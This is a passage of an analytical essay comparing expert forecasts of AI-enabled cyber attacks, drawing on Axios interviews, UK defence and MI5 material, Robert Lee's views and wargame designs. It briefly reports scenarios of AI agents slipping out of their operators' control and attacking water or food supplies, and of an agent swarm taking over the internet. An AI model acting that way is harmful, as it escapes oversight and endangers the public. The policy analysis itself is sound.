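Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyber attack would look like and what worried them most about recent advances. Leon Panetta, the former defence secretary, compared such an attack to "several nuclear bombs being used to totally paralyze another country". He thought AI might also strike the backup systems a country would need to recover.

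Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected a much narrower attack. It might cut power to a big city or several Midwestern cities, or disrupt the water supply somewhere. He thought the attacker would choose a few targets or one industry, because it would make no sense to use up its best weapons on everything at once.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, described an accident in which a non-state group loses control of its AI agents and they attack something poorly protected, such as water or food supplies. He also said in Axios' *The Big One* that a state already inside such systems might cause an outage by mistake. He doubted that states would attack the United States deliberately, because they know Washington might respond beyond cyberspace. Several of the seven strategists thought accidental escalation was at least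 as likely as a targeted attack.

Panetta was talking about what AI might make possible, Mandia about what a sensible attacker would choose, and Nakasone about how a disaster might start without anyone choosing it. All three could be right, because a weapon might be able to paralyse a country, its owner might prefer to hit one industry, and the worst damage might still come from an agent that nobody could stop.

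Others gave different answers. Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expected familiar methods to evolve quietly as attackers manipulated the data that automated systems rely on. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that AI would make leaders overconfident and more willing to attack. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was certain that an attack of unprecedented scale was coming, perhaps in one year or in five, and suggested Russia as a possible culprit.

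The reporters assumed there would be a major attack, so the interviews can't show how likely one is. The seven people interviewed were chosen for their past jobs and are not a representative sample, and their brief answers leave out most of their reasoning. The interviews are useful mainly for the mechanisms they suggest. Martin (2025), who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that earlier predictions of catastrophe, including Panetta's own "cyber Pearl Harbor", have not come true, and that official statistics in most developed countries tend not to attribute any deaths to cyber attacks.

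### The Ministry of Defence and the word "existential"

Britain's Ministry of Defence has given one of the starkest official warnings, if a headline on the technology site The Stack is a fair summary: *AI cyberattacks will wreak "existential" damage, Ministry of Defence warns*. The sentence quoted beneath it is milder. It states that no cyber operation has yet caused large-scale death or destruction, but that future ones "may well result in significant collateral damage".

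Collateral damage is harm that an attacker causes to people or things it was not aiming at. An attack could cause a great deal of it and still be a limited operation that went wrong, as NotPetya was. Such damage is different from a threat to a state's existence, and the quoted sentence doesn't connect the two. "Existential" also has no stated threshold. McNamara's measure of a destroyed society was partly arbitrary, but anyone could compare it with an estimate of the dead.

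The UK Ministry of Defence's longer work on future war, *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), is more cautious. The ministry's analysts prepared it through workshops with military, scientific and foreign partners, and tested their conclusions against five possible futures. They sorted the conclusions into "good bets" that appear in all five, "probable bets" that appear in many, and unlikely developments that would have profound effects. The document does not represent official policy.

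None of these lists includes a cyber attack that ruins a country. The analysts expect cyber weapons to let a few people cause significant effects, and they consider it a good bet that armed factions could acquire more of the capabilities that only states used to have. They list a general war in space as unlikely, along with a world in which states respect established international law. The omission of a ruinous cyber attack offers little reassurance, because the analysts were looking for features common to many futures and say they did not try to cover every scenario.

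### Robert Lee and the present danger

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said in a Financial Times article, retold in Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, that matters were not as bad as people liked to imagine but worse than most people realised. He is one of many security specialists who think AI leaders' talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the attacks that states and criminals already carry out with AI's help. The article contrasts this view with Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet.

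According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, another Romanian account of the article, Lee thinks it safe to say that cyber attacks on industrial equipment will kill people. He agrees with Amodei about the deaths but gives different reasons. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence learned a great deal from their attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, and he expects they could attack on a larger scale by putting such knowledge into an AI model. Attackers using AI can also skip much of the study that industrial equipment used to require.

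Anyone who judges the danger only by counting deaths would miss one of Lee's examples, an attack that killed no one. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack could have caused a major accident, but the malicious software unexpectedly shut the plant down.

Other investigators rely on larger numbers of cases. Charl van der Walt of the security firm Orange Cyberdefense has followed cyber extortion, in which criminals steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. His team recorded about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of this year's attackers may have used AI tools, but he found no automated attack led by AI. This is good evidence about criminals, who want money and have no reason to try anything difficult when a fake email will work, but poor evidence about states. Marcus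 Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best tools for later, and he points out that outsiders see only the tools those countries use.

According to Adevărul, Martin's worst reasonable scenario is a much stronger version of WannaCry or NotPetya that gets out of control by accident, with AI playing some part. He imagines hospitals turning away ambulances, schools unable to pay their bills and shops unable to take payments. This would be worse than anything in van der Walt's records but much milder than Panetta's scenario.

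Lee and Amodei both have a commercial stake in this argument. Lee's company sells protection for industrial equipment, so a focus on present attacks suits his business. Amodei sells AI models, and critics have accused the industry of exaggerating their power. These interests don't make either man wrong, but they are reasons to ask what each can observe. Lee sees the attacks his customers suffer, while Amodei sees what unreleased models can do in tests. Lee might therefore be slow to notice a sudden change, and Amodei might underestimate how much harder it is to attack a real pumping station than a simulated one.

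### How much comes from the question

The question a strategist is asked shapes the answer, and Michael Sulmeyer is the clearest example. In his paper, he argued that AI agents could turn cyber attack into a strategic weapon with broad and sustained effects. When Axios asked him to picture an attack, he described how easily someone could tell an AI model to find vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. A hospital attack is a plausible next step, and many such steps might add up to a strategic campaign. Someone who read only the interview might place him much closer to Mandia than to Panetta.

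Lee and Amodei also agree more than their quotations suggest. Both expect deaths, and they differ mainly over what will cause them and which danger deserves attention first. The second question is partly a matter of priorities, which incident reports cannot settle. Design explains even more of the gap between the RAND and CSIS exercises. RAND's players faced an enemy that wanted nothing from them, while CSIS gave its AI the task of delaying an enemy fleet, so it is not surprising that the exercises reached different conclusions.

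Strategists' judgements would probably differ much less if they all answered the same question, such as whether a state at war could, within five years, keep a third of a large country without power and water for three months. Mandia and Panetta would then have to disagree about something specific. Mandia assumes that strong cyber weapons are scarce, so using them everywhere is wasteful. AI might make that assumption out of date by reducing the effort each attempt takes. But an attacker also gives up hidden access when it strikes, and more computing power does not replace access that took years to gain.

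No rewording would remove all of the disagreement, because some of the evidence is missing. Nobody outside a few governments knows what the strongest states are holding back. Nobody has measured how well AI agents perform against live industrial equipment with alert staff, or how quickly a region recovers under repeated attack. The exercises can't fill these gaps, because their designers had to assume the answers to write the scenarios.

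Better exercises could narrow the dispute. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again, perhaps with players who can identify the attacker quickly or whose infrastructure is better protected. If the attacker were a known state making a demand, the game could also show whether players considered giving in and how far they trusted the promise that the attack would then stop. CSIS could run an exercise in which China is losing the war and the AI can attack power and water supplies. A future Delphi panel could estimate the extent and length of an outage separately, and say whether it expects the attacker to want anything.

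Intelligence agencies have evidence that these methods can't provide. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). Its analysts will draw on expertise from several bodies and on all kinds of sources, presumably including intercepted messages and informants. They may learn what a hostile state has prepared and what it intends, which outsiders mostly have to infer from its past attacks. But the public will find it hard to check their conclusions, and secret sources can't help much with an AI that nobody directs. McCallum conceded that people have never faced an opponent that can out-think them.
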